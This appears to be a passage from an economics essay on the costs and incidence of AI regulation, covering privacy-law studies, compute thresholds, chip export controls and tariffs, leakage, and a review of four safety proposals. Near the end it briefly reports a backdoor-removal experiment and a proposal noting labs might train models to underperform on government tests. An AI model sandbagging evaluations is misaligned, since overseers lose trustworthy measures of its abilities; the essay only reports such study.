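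American investors also pulled back from EU ventures. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. The effects were stronger for new and data-related ventures, which is a reason to expect a similar effect on AI startups.

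The weakness here is the comparison group, because an investor who skips a deal in Berlin may do one in Boston instead. The comparison then counts the same money as both a loss to Europe and a gain to America. Venture investment averaged about 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. If American investment is 3.5 times as large and a tenth of European deals move across the Atlantic, the measured drop is 12.5% instead of 10%, a modest exaggeration. Some of the missing American money also returned through joint deals, since the chance that a deal combined EU and American investors rose by about 37%.

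The GDPR also affected which suppliers businesses chose. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the first week of enforcement, websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for EU users. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained share. A hospital worried about an AI law might likewise choose the largest supplier.

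However, Johnson and colleagues also found that both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. Market shares don't show whether prices rose or small vendors closed. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) treats the 17% as a sign that small firms' position is worsening, which is hard to reconcile with how both changes later faded.

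*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), the best-designed of these studies, finds the smallest costs. It used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. That matches the response expected from a 22% rise in the cost of data. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software.

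Those percentages amount to €18.1 billion a year. The incidence formula applies because the cost grows with output. The EU has roughly 200 million households, so full pass-through would cost each household about €90 a year, and 75% pass-through about €68. The estimate leaves out multinational firms, one-time costs and lost innovation. It could also understate the effect of a similar law on AI developers, whose main inputs are data and computing.

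### Whether small firms really pay more

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review that draws on some of these studies, finds that overall costs are modest but describes as robust the finding that uniform duties burden small firms most. That somewhat overstates the evidence. Demirer and colleagues found smaller cost increases at larger firms, but they describe the evidence as suggestive, and the rise in concentration was mostly temporary.

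In interviews for *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), small firms generally had trouble naming any extra costs from data protection law, and one said its only cost was the "minimal" fee it paid to the British regulator. One larger company put data protection at 15% of its legal budget, and another at less than 5%. Interviews can't establish whether small firms reported low costs because the law required little of them or because they did little to comply.

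This fits Trebbi and Zhang's finding that the regulatory burden peaks at firms with around 500 employees, which are too small to spread the cost of a legal department over billions in revenue. In AI, the heaviest burden might therefore fall on a developer with one successful product rather than on a three-person startup.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

The first duties under the EU AI Act began only in 2025, and the EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. Studies so far therefore mostly measure how people reacted to the announcement of a law.

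Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, find that AI applications to the European Patent Office rose by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world between 2016–20 and 2021. They conclude that EU rules don't suppress innovation and can promote it when combined with subsidies. But their only year of data after the "shock" is 2021, when the Act was a draft and not yet binding. Patent counts also omit startups that were never founded. They attribute just 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, but they measure regulation with a general index of product market rules that isn't specific to data or AI.

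In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) found no lasting, statistically significant change in approvals or new patents for healthcare devices that use AI after the Act was announced. The study covers a period before the Act's main duties applied.

Startups provide some contrary evidence. Fewer AI companies formed in the EU, relative to the United States, in the two and a half years after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021. But ChatGPT appeared midway through that period and set off an investment boom centered on California, so comparing the two regions can't isolate the law's effect.

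Surveys show more harm to firms from regulation than the patent data does. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays caused by regulation, with average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of developers at small European tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had not. These figures are companies' own estimates, and a company that blames regulation for a late product may have had other problems too.

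TechRound's structural complaint is easier to check. The high-risk duties depend on what a product does, so a three-person startup whose software screens job applicants has the same core requirements as a company with 10,000 employees. The Act gives small firms some relief, including simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Sharing the fixed cost of compliance could help more. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined how developers refer to the law on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, recommends that platforms provide automated checks and documentation templates. A platform would then pay once for work that thousands of developers would otherwise each do themselves.

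### Exemptions, and the incentive to stay small

Lawmakers more often protect small firms with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. For AI models, the quantity has usually been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models.

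A tenfold difference greatly changes the burden of a fixed fee. The table is based on an assumed chip speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and an assumed cost of $2 an hour per chip.

| Operations used in training | Cost of the computing | A $10 million audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 720% |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 72% |
| 10²⁶ | $139 million | 7% |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

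An audit requirement that starts at 10²⁶ operations exempts small developers without a separate rule on company size. A requirement that starts at 10²⁵ would nearly double the cost of the smallest models it covers, and small companies will make more of these models as chips get cheaper.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A fixed revenue line creates a problem of its own. If crossing it costs a developer *C* a year and each extra dollar of revenue brings *m* in profit, the developer is worse off until its revenue has grown past the line by

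*C / m*.

If a rule imposes a $10 million cost on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, a company that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar would rather have $499 million in revenue than anything between $500 million and about $550 million. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms just below the threshold "bunching."

The best-known case is France, where many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The New Statesman noted that more French firms had 49 employees than 45, and that the number dropped sharply at 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used that cluster to estimate what the laws cost in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). When firms stay small to avoid the laws, productive managers are left running small companies, and the economy loses the extra output they could have produced. In a revised version, Garicano and colleagues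 put the burden at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

More surprisingly, the study found that small firms gained the most, because they were exempt from the rules and their larger rivals weren't. Workers lost the most, even though most of the laws existed to protect them, because firms that hire less also pay less. An early version of the study put the total loss below 1% of GDP if wages can fall, and above 5% if they can't, since people then lose jobs instead of pay.

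There are too few frontier developers to draw a similar graph, and a company growing from $400 million to $4 billion in revenue is very unlikely to hold itself below $500 million. A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer can stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and get the remaining capability by other means, such as letting the model compute for longer before each answer. It could also train a small model to imitate a large one.

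Exemptions for small firms can also exempt dangerous models. If a company with 20 employees releases a model that helps people make pathogens, the company's size doesn't reduce the harm. Lawmakers could phase duties in gradually as firms grow, which weakens the incentive to stay just below a threshold, or let officials choose which firms need the heaviest duties. India's data protection law takes the second approach, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that the government might use this power for purposes other than reducing the burden on small firms.

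### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

In the example of six developers, each survivor paid $20 million in fees and gained about $410 million. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees.

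Some actions by AI companies fit this account. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models, and a license is a fixed cost. As the previous section described, the head of the Federal Trade Commission has questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together.

Large technology companies have often objected to AI regulation themselves. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the AI Act could stifle competition and reduce investment. Tomić and Dragičević note that Meta and Apple have complained about EU rules when releasing new AI features there. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill. France Digitale, which represents startups, also objected to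 the AI Act's burdens, so complaints about that law came from both large and small companies.

Altman also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors. A company seeking protection from startups would want high fixed costs and no exemptions. A $500 million threshold does little to protect it from them, though it could slow a mid-sized rival about to cross it. Laufer and colleagues' supply-chain model offers an innocent explanation for wanting a law, which is that it makes the promises of a company's suppliers or customers credible.

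Motives for lobbying are hard to prove, and an analyst usually doesn't need to prove them. A rule that drives out competitors harms customers even if everyone who lobbied for it was sincere. The useful evidence is in the text of the bill: which costs are fixed, the threshold at which they start, and which firms are near that threshold.

### Workers, when AI arrives later

Users in general bear the costs of delay, but some people gain when AI arrives late. Suppose a company could replace 2,000 customer service workers, each paid $40,000 a year, with an AI system. The workers' pay totals $80 million a year, and the system costs $30 million. Competition forces the company to pass the $50 million in savings on to customers. A rule then delays the system by a month.

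Customers lose a month of savings, or $4.2 million. Workers gain about $1.4 million, which is less than a full month's pay of $6.7 million because most of them would have found other jobs. This assumes that a displaced worker spends three months unemployed and then earns 20% less. The delay gives each worker one more month at the old wage instead of the new one, worth $667, and postpones the unemployment, worth about $25 at a 3% discount rate, for a total of about $690.

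On these numbers, a short delay helps workers much less than it costs customers, because it postpones job losses without preventing them. A delay would help more if the company used the time to shrink through normal turnover instead of layoffs, because some workers would then never lose their jobs. Few workers would leave through turnover in a month, but many could over two years.

Other workers lose from the delay. A freelance translator may lose business to AI, while a small shop owner may use the same system to write contracts that a lawyer would have charged for. An analysis that treats "workers" as one group or counts only the jobs AI eliminates will miss this difference.

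### Who pays for data centers' electricity

Households that never use AI can pay for it through their electricity bills. Much of a bill covers power lines, substations and other fixed costs, which a utility spreads over all the electricity it sells. A new data center adds to those costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity, so it pays a share of the existing ones.

In the example below, a utility has $1 billion a year in grid costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A data center would buy another 2.5 billion, and every customer pays the same rate.

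| | Grid cost per kilowatt-hour | Change for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 10¢ | |
| Data center adds $150 million a year in grid costs | 9.2¢ | −$80 |
| Data center adds $500 million | 12¢ | +$200 |
| Utility spends the $500 million, but the data center never opens | 15¢ | +$500 |

Other customers benefit as long as the new costs stay below the $250 million that the data center would pay at the old rate. The last row shows the worst case, which matters for AI policy because households could pay for unused equipment if a government slows AI development after utilities have built for it. An analysis of a rule that slows development should include that cost unless a contract assigns it to the developer.

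Ohio's regulator approved contracts of this kind in 2025. New data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. That shifts most of the risk in the last row to the companies that asked for the power.

Such contracts don't fix the price of power itself. In much of the United States, grid operators pay power plants in advance to be available, through auctions that set one price for everyone. When data centers increase demand faster than companies can build plants, that price rises for all customers, and the owners of existing plants collect the difference. The independent monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., calculated that data centers had added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year beginning in June 2025. Poorer households spend a larger share of their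 income on electricity, so higher rates hurt them more.

### Counting a poor household's dollar for more

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. But $100 matters more to someone who earns $20,000 a year than to someone who earns $200,000. Distributional weights adjust for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by

*(Y₀ / Y)^ε*,

where *Y* is the group's income, *Y₀* is a reference income and *ε* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *ε* is zero, every dollar counts equally.

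In the example of the delayed customer service system, the workers earn $40,000. If the customers earn $120,000 on average and serve as the reference group, an *ε* of 1.3 gives each dollar a worker gains or loses a weight of 3^1.3, or about 4.2.

| | Workers' gain from the delay | Customers' loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $1.4 million | $4.2 million | −$2.8 million |
| Customers earn $120,000, *ε* = 1.3 | $5.8 million | $4.2 million | +$1.6 million |
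| Customers earn $80,000, *ε* = 1.3 | $3.4 million | $4.2 million | −$0.8 million |

The weights reverse the result in the second row but not in the third, and the two rows differ only in a guess about customers' incomes. The break-even income is about $94,000. For most AI products, nobody has good enough data to tell whether customers' incomes are above or below such a threshold.

Many economists object that a government could help the workers more cheaply by letting the system launch on time and paying them $1.4 million out of the customers' savings. This would leave the workers as well off as the delay would, and the customers $2.8 million better off. The argument is strong when someone will make the payment, but often nobody does, and the choice is then between the delay and no help.

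In the United States, the revoked 2023 version of Circular A-4 let agencies use weights and suggested an *ε* of 1.4. The 2003 text now in force calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses, with no weights in the total. Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, has allowed weights and suggested an *ε* of 1.3, with the unweighted result shown alongside. An American agency would therefore report a loss of $2.8 million from the delay and discuss the workers separately, while a British department could report the table's first two rows.

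American agencies ignore income in one large item, the value of reducing the risk of death. They use the same value of a statistical life for everyone, although richer people will pay more to reduce their own risk. If an AI accident would mostly kill poor people, agencies already value those lives at more than the people themselves would be able to pay.

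## Trade: export controls, tariffs and rules that reach abroad

Many AI policies change who buys what across a border. Trade economists ask who would have bought a product without the policy, where that buyer turns instead, and who gets the product now.

### What happens when a government blocks a chip sale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A blocked sale has several effects:

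1. The chipmaker loses the sale.
2. It has less money for research, and less reason to do it, because fewer buyers share the cost of each new design.
3. The Chinese buyer looks for a substitute from a Chinese maker or a third country.
4. Some chips reach China anyway, through middlemen elsewhere.
5. Buyers at home may get the chips that China would have bought.

The cost of the lost sale depends mostly on whether chips are scarce. Suppose a maker can produce 100 chips at $10,000 each. It sells 80 at home for $30,000 and 20 in China for $33,000, and then the government bans the Chinese sales. (All of these numbers are invented.)

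| Situation at home | Maker loses | Home buyers gain | Country loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers are waiting for chips at $30,000 | $60,000 | $0 or more | At most $60,000 |
| Buyers take 20 more only if the price falls to $28,000 | $260,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 |
| Nobody at home wants more chips | $460,000 | $0 | $460,000 |

The maker loses only the $3,000 price difference on each chip when buyers are waiting, but the whole $23,000 margin when it has spare capacity. In the middle case, most of the maker's loss is a gain to its American customers, so the company's estimate of the damage would be more than three times the loss to the country.

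Scarcity also makes the ban more effective. When chipmakers have spare capacity, China gets 20 fewer chips and nobody else gets more. When chips are scarce, American companies get those 20, so the gap in computing power grows by 40 chips instead of 20. Anyone worried about racing between American labs might see the extra chips at home as a drawback.

Rerouting reduces both the costs and the benefits of a ban. If middlemen buy five of the 20 chips and resell them in China, the maker recovers a quarter of its lost sales, but the ban keeps only 15 chips out.

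Scarcity probably won't last. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, treats the supply of computing hardware as highly inelastic in the short run, because chip factories and the machines inside them take years to build. Over time, a chipmaker that loses a large market will order less new capacity, and the cost of the ban will get closer to the one in the table's last row.

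### What earlier export controls cost American firms

The best estimates of these costs come from *Securing Technological Leadership*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They studied how American suppliers fared when the Commerce Department put their Chinese customers on its export control lists. They compared each supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

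Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected from the market's movements, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. The study's 95% range for the fall up to two days after the announcement is 1.5% to 3.8%, which implies a total loss of roughly $80 billion to $200 billion.

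The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, ending 50% to 75% more of these relationships than similar firms did. They may have feared that those customers would resell to listed companies, which could put the American supplier in breach of the law. Strict enforcement against rerouting therefore also discourages legal sales.

The evidence on research funding is weaker. Cash flow fell by a fifth of its average value, but investment in buildings and equipment didn't fall significantly, and the study didn't measure research spending. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), models how lost revenue would reduce research spending. But it assumes that American chipmakers lose access to China's commercial market, which goes well beyond a ban on the most advanced chips.

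Chinese companies adapted better than the American ones. The listed firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Foreign companies that already sold to them also gained revenue. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, a Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. Chinese firms bought more of its machines for years, until the Netherlands restricted those exports too. American controls therefore work best when no other country can supply the product, or when the countries that can supply it join in.

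The study's results don't carry over easily to AI chips in 2026. The suppliers found no new customers at home or in allied countries within three years, which puts them in the last row of the table. A maker of scarce AI chips would be closer to the first row. The listings also ended in 2022 and covered many kinds of electronics and machinery.

The study also did not measure security benefits, so it can't show whether the controls were worthwhile. If their whole cost were $130 billion and the disaster they guard against would cost $10 trillion, they would break even by cutting its probability by 1.3 percentage points in total. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, finds no reason for export controls in a model that counts only consumption. The case for them therefore has to rest on security, which most cost estimates leave out, although Crosignani and colleagues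 cite a model by Liu and co-authors in which broad semiconductor restrictions could make Americans better off.

### The approved chips that China kept out

In January 2026 the US government began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful older-generation Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that officials had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, and they lose value as newer chips come out.

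A new American ban therefore can't cost Nvidia sales that Beijing would have blocked anyway. Even if every quarter matched the $2.4 billion, a complete ban would cost $9.6 billion a year in revenue, minus whatever other customers paid for the same chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing's refusal weakens one version of this argument for selling, that sales keep China dependent on American technology and deprive its own chipmakers of customers. China turned away American chips when its companies needed more computing power, because it wanted to reduce that dependence. The earlier controls may have strengthened China's resolve, but permission to sell no longer seems enough to reverse it.

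The United States also charged a 25% tariff on the approved chips as they passed through the country from Taiwan to China, so the tariff worked like a tax on exports to China. Such a tax makes economic sense if each chip does some harm to American security and the tax roughly equals that harm. A 25% rate would be far too low for a chip used to train military systems and too high for one used to recommend videos. Nobody appears to have based the rate on an estimate of the harm.

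### Why a tariff on chips is a tax on domestic AI

Export controls raise the cost of computing in China. A tariff on imported chips raises it at home, because data centers are built mostly from imported parts. If chips are a share *s* of a data center's cost, the country imports a share *m* of them, and the tariff rate is *t*, the cost of the data center rises by

*s·m·t*,

provided that sellers pass on the whole tariff and builders don't change what they buy.

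*The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts chips' share of data center costs (*s*) at 54% and uses 60% for the share of chips that are imported (*m*). A 25% tariff on all imported chips would then add 8.1%, or about $220 billion, to the $2.7 trillion that the United States is on course to spend by 2030. According to the presidential proclamation on chip tariffs, the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, which would make *m* 90% and the increase about 12%. CSIS's largest estimate, an extra $1.4 trillion under a 100% tariff, applies the tariff to every chip. Applying it only to the 60% that CSIS counts as imported gives about $0.9 trillion.

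The actual tariff is much narrower. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from January 15, 2026, but exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and several other uses. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 almost entirely free of the tariff.

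Goods for AI also faced lower rates under the broader tariffs of 2025, averaging 4.5% by the end of that year, compared with 12.1% for other goods, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). The Supreme Court struck down many of those tariffs in February 2026, as American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions* recounts, so the gap has probably changed.

The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to update the president on data-center chips by July 1 but had not published an update by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The proclamation also outlines a second phase of broader tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). CSIS expects a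 tariff with that exemption to add little to the cost of data centers, since most of the large companies involved have promised to manufacture in America.

### Estimates of a broad chip tariff

The most alarming estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body that also funded the CSIS brief. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building data centers and put $900 billion of investment at risk from 2027 to 2031. CCIA presents this as a cost of $180 billion a year.

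Lost investment is not the same as economic loss, because a company that cancels a data center still has the money. If a project is worth more than its cost including the tax, the company will build it anyway. The canceled projects are therefore worth at most 15.6% more than they would have cost. If the average is half of that, canceling $180 billion of projects loses about $14 billion of value a year:

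*½ × 0.156 × $180 billion*.

Spillovers could make the loss much larger. If each dollar of AI investment also brought 20 cents of benefits to people outside the company (an invented figure), the tariff would cost another $36 billion a year. The loss could also be smaller than estimated, because CCIA's earlier version of the estimate counted delayed projects together with canceled ones, and a late data center still has most of its value.

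CCIA also argues that tariffs make no sense during a shortage. A shortage slows the building of data centers, but it also changes who pays the tariff. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips is fixed for now, American companies buy 60% of them, and buyers everywhere have an elasticity of demand of −1. A 25% tariff then raises the American price by only 10%, because chipmakers accept 12% less per chip to keep selling everything they make. Buyers in other countries pay 12% less and take about 14% more chips. Americans bear some of the chipmakers' loss, because Nvidia is an American company even though its chips come from Taiwan. The tariff would also undermine export controls meant to keep the country's lead in computing.

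ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates the effect on the whole economy in four steps:

1. A blanket 25% tariff raises prices by 22.6%, since chips already pay an average of 2.4%.
2. With an elasticity of −1.15, purchases fall by 26%, or $12.5 billion of the $48.1 billion in yearly chip imports.
3. The loss is 3.2% of the country's stock of computing and communications equipment, which ITIF puts at $396 billion.
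4. Each 1% fall in that stock lowers GDP by 0.06%, so GDP falls by 0.19% in the first year.

By the tenth year, the yearly loss reaches 0.60%. But the $396 billion is a share of manufacturers' equipment and looks far too small for the whole country. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* reports that the United States imported $379 billion of AI-related products in 2025 alone. A stock four times as large would reduce the first-year effect from 0.19% to about 0.05%. The $48.1 billion also leaves out chips that arrive inside other products, such as servers, which CSIS estimates are about 80% of the chips the country imports. These two problems push the estimate in opposite directions and could offset each other, leaving 0.19% about right.

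None of these estimates includes the value of security, the official reason for the tariff. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. If that would cost the United States $1 trillion, a tariff that costs $14 billion a year would have to lower the yearly probability of a cutoff by 1.4 percentage points to break even, or reduce the damage by an equivalent amount.

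A tariff can reduce the damage only if it moves production. CSIS cites Morris Chang of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, as saying that production costs 50% more at its Arizona plant. A 25% tariff can exceed that extra cost because it can apply to a chip's price instead of its production cost. For the invented chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, manufacturing in Arizona adds $5,000 and the tariff adds $7,500. The tariff would therefore favor Arizona for such a chip, but not for a cheap one with a thin margin.

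New American plants take more than three years to start production, so the tariff would impose costs well before it brought benefits. The current exemption for data centers avoids most of the cost but also removes most of the incentive to move AI chip production to the United States.

### When the activity moves away from the rule

A domestic safety rule can have effects abroad even if it isn't about trade. It can cause leakage, which is the movement of a regulated activity to places or firms that the rule does not reach. Developers can move, customers can switch to foreign products, and lower domestic demand for chips can make them cheaper for buyers elsewhere.

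Suppose a rule removes an amount *A* of risky development at home, a share *ℓ* of it reappears abroad, and each unit abroad is *k* times as dangerous. The rule's net effect is

*A·(1 − ℓ·k)*.

If 30% moves to developers who are equally careful, 70% of the benefit remains. If those developers are twice as dangerous, 40% remains. If they are four times as dangerous, the rule makes the world less safe, even though every domestic statistic would show an improvement.

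Leakage depends heavily on how lawmakers write the rule. A rule on where companies train models gives them a reason to train elsewhere, but they can't avoid a rule on which models they may sell to local customers by moving their offices. The hypothetical audit rule described earlier would leak less if it covered every model sold in the country, wherever the developer was based. Some developers might then withhold their models, and users could still download unaudited ones from abroad.

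### When the rule spreads instead

A rule in a large market can also spread beyond it, because a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the home of the EU's institutions. Other governments can copy the law too, as many did with Europe's data protection rules.

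A company that stays in the European market will apply a European rule worldwide if a separate version of its product would cost more than extending the rule to its other customers. The table uses invented numbers for a developer with 100 million users outside Europe.

| European duty | Yearly cost of extending it worldwide | Yearly cost of a separate version | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model for dangerous capabilities | $0 once the test is done | $50 million | Every user gets the tested model |
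| Provide human review at 40 cents per user per month | $480 million | $50 million | Only Europeans get human review |

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as evaluation and documentation, mostly resemble the first row, so they are more likely to spread. Its requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems resemble the second row.

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) presents ITIF's case against the Act's reach abroad. The Act binds any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU, and those providers are mostly American. American chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for its strictest duties, seven are American and one is European. Nagrath argues that compliance costs and the threat of fines will leave American companies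 with less to invest and will help China catch up.

Those figures support the claim that American companies will do most of the compliance work. They don't show how much that work will cost, and Nagrath gives no total. Those companies may not bear the whole cost, since European customers may pay part of any cost that grows with sales.

Nagrath's concern about fines is partly justified. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide revenue, which would be $19.7 billion for Microsoft, more than the $13 billion a year its AI business was bringing in. But the 7% limit is for banned practices, and the limit for breaching most other duties is 3%, or about $8.5 billion. A company that complies pays no fine, so neither figure is an expected cost. A fine based only on European AI revenue might also be too small to deter a very large company.

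The comparison with China is less convincing. Nagrath says Chinese companies face no comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe, where their chatbots get 0.03% of the traffic. Few American companies would consider it an advantage to avoid the burden by having so few European customers. An American developer that has already tested a model for Europe also pays nothing more to sell it in Africa or Southeast Asia, so the test is no reason to charge more there.

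The independent evidence is indirect and suggests smaller effects. In the studies described earlier, Demirer and colleagues found that Europe's data protection law raised firms' total costs only slightly, and Graham and Nur Akcan found no lasting effect on healthcare AI from the Act's announcement. There is also little sign that companies are moving to Chinese models. Nagrath cites a German survey in which 2% of companies that use AI relied on DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, both Chinese, while more than 76% relied on American models. One survey can't show whether the Chinese share is rising.

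Nagrath's argument also leaves out the Act's safety benefits, some of which would reach people outside Europe. If a test done for European regulators leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw in a model it sells everywhere, Americans are safer too. An American estimate of the Act's costs should count that benefit, and an estimate of its effects on everyone should count the costs to American shareholders.

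## Why technically trained safety researchers leave these effects out

Critics often complain that people who write AI safety proposals ignore costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* blames newcomers' "relative inexperience in the realm of public policy" and warns of "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, a phrase from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Its author, the economist James Broughel, works for a group that favors deregulation, but the complaint is easy to test. If it is right, safety proposals should contain little about what a rule would cost, how companies would respond and who would pay.

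### What four proposals cover

Four proposals are a sample, not a survey, and nobody drew these at random. They do span three years and several kinds of author.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards for frontier developers, reporting to regulators and possibly licenses. The paper is now mostly of historical interest because California and the EU have made some of its ideas law. It concedes that every rule has compliance costs, which slow innovation, all else equal. It also notes that developers might move abroad, rules might strengthen the largest companies, and small developers might need subsidies to comply. Its sections on regulation and on the limits of the proposal contain no dollar figures.

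*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national rules for large training runs, an international inspection agency, an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that don't take part, and a joint AI project led by the United States. Belfield expects compliance to cost "a small fraction" of development but doesn't estimate the fraction. That is probably right for paperwork, but the plan could eventually require a regulator's approval before each large training run. Under the earlier assumptions about delay, a one-month wait costs $500 million, half the development cost of a $1 billion model.

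Belfield predicts smuggling and "compute havens", countries that attract developers by not regulating them. Under the plan, allied governments and companies would share the cost of the joint project, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield expects governments to borrow their share instead of paying it directly out of taxes, and this borrowing would add to public debt.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose requiring developers to publish a small imitation of each frontier model so that outsiders can test safety methods on it. They cite an experiment in which researchers learned a correction on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and applied it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The correction cut the success rate of a planted back door from about 100% to under 5% in both larger models. They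 budget $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters and double that for staff, which they put at 0.2% of the cost of training the full model.

The paper's budget doesn't fit its proposal. An analog must train on the same data as the original and have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The paper acknowledges that, with the same data, computing costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An analog of a model that cost $1 billion to train should therefore cost $5 million to $50 million. The paper expects savings from sharing data and infrastructure with the main training run, but 98% of its budget is for chip time, and the analog needs its own chip time.

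A developer would presumably choose the smallest size allowed, so $5 million is the better guess. That is still cheap, and because the cost grows with the size of the original model, it doesn't burden small developers disproportionately, as a fixed audit fee does. Lost sales could matter more. If free analogs took 1% of sales from a developer with $10 billion of revenue, it would lose $100 million a year. The paper reports that Meta's open models did not measurably harm its sales of AI services, but Meta earns its money from advertising, so this is weak evidence about a company that depends on selling access to its models.

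The fourth proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, dates from August 2026. One of its options would require labs to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The post gives a good account of how labs might cheat, such as by stockpiling training data during a pause, training models to underperform on the government's tests, or pressing risk assessors for favorable ratings. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped.

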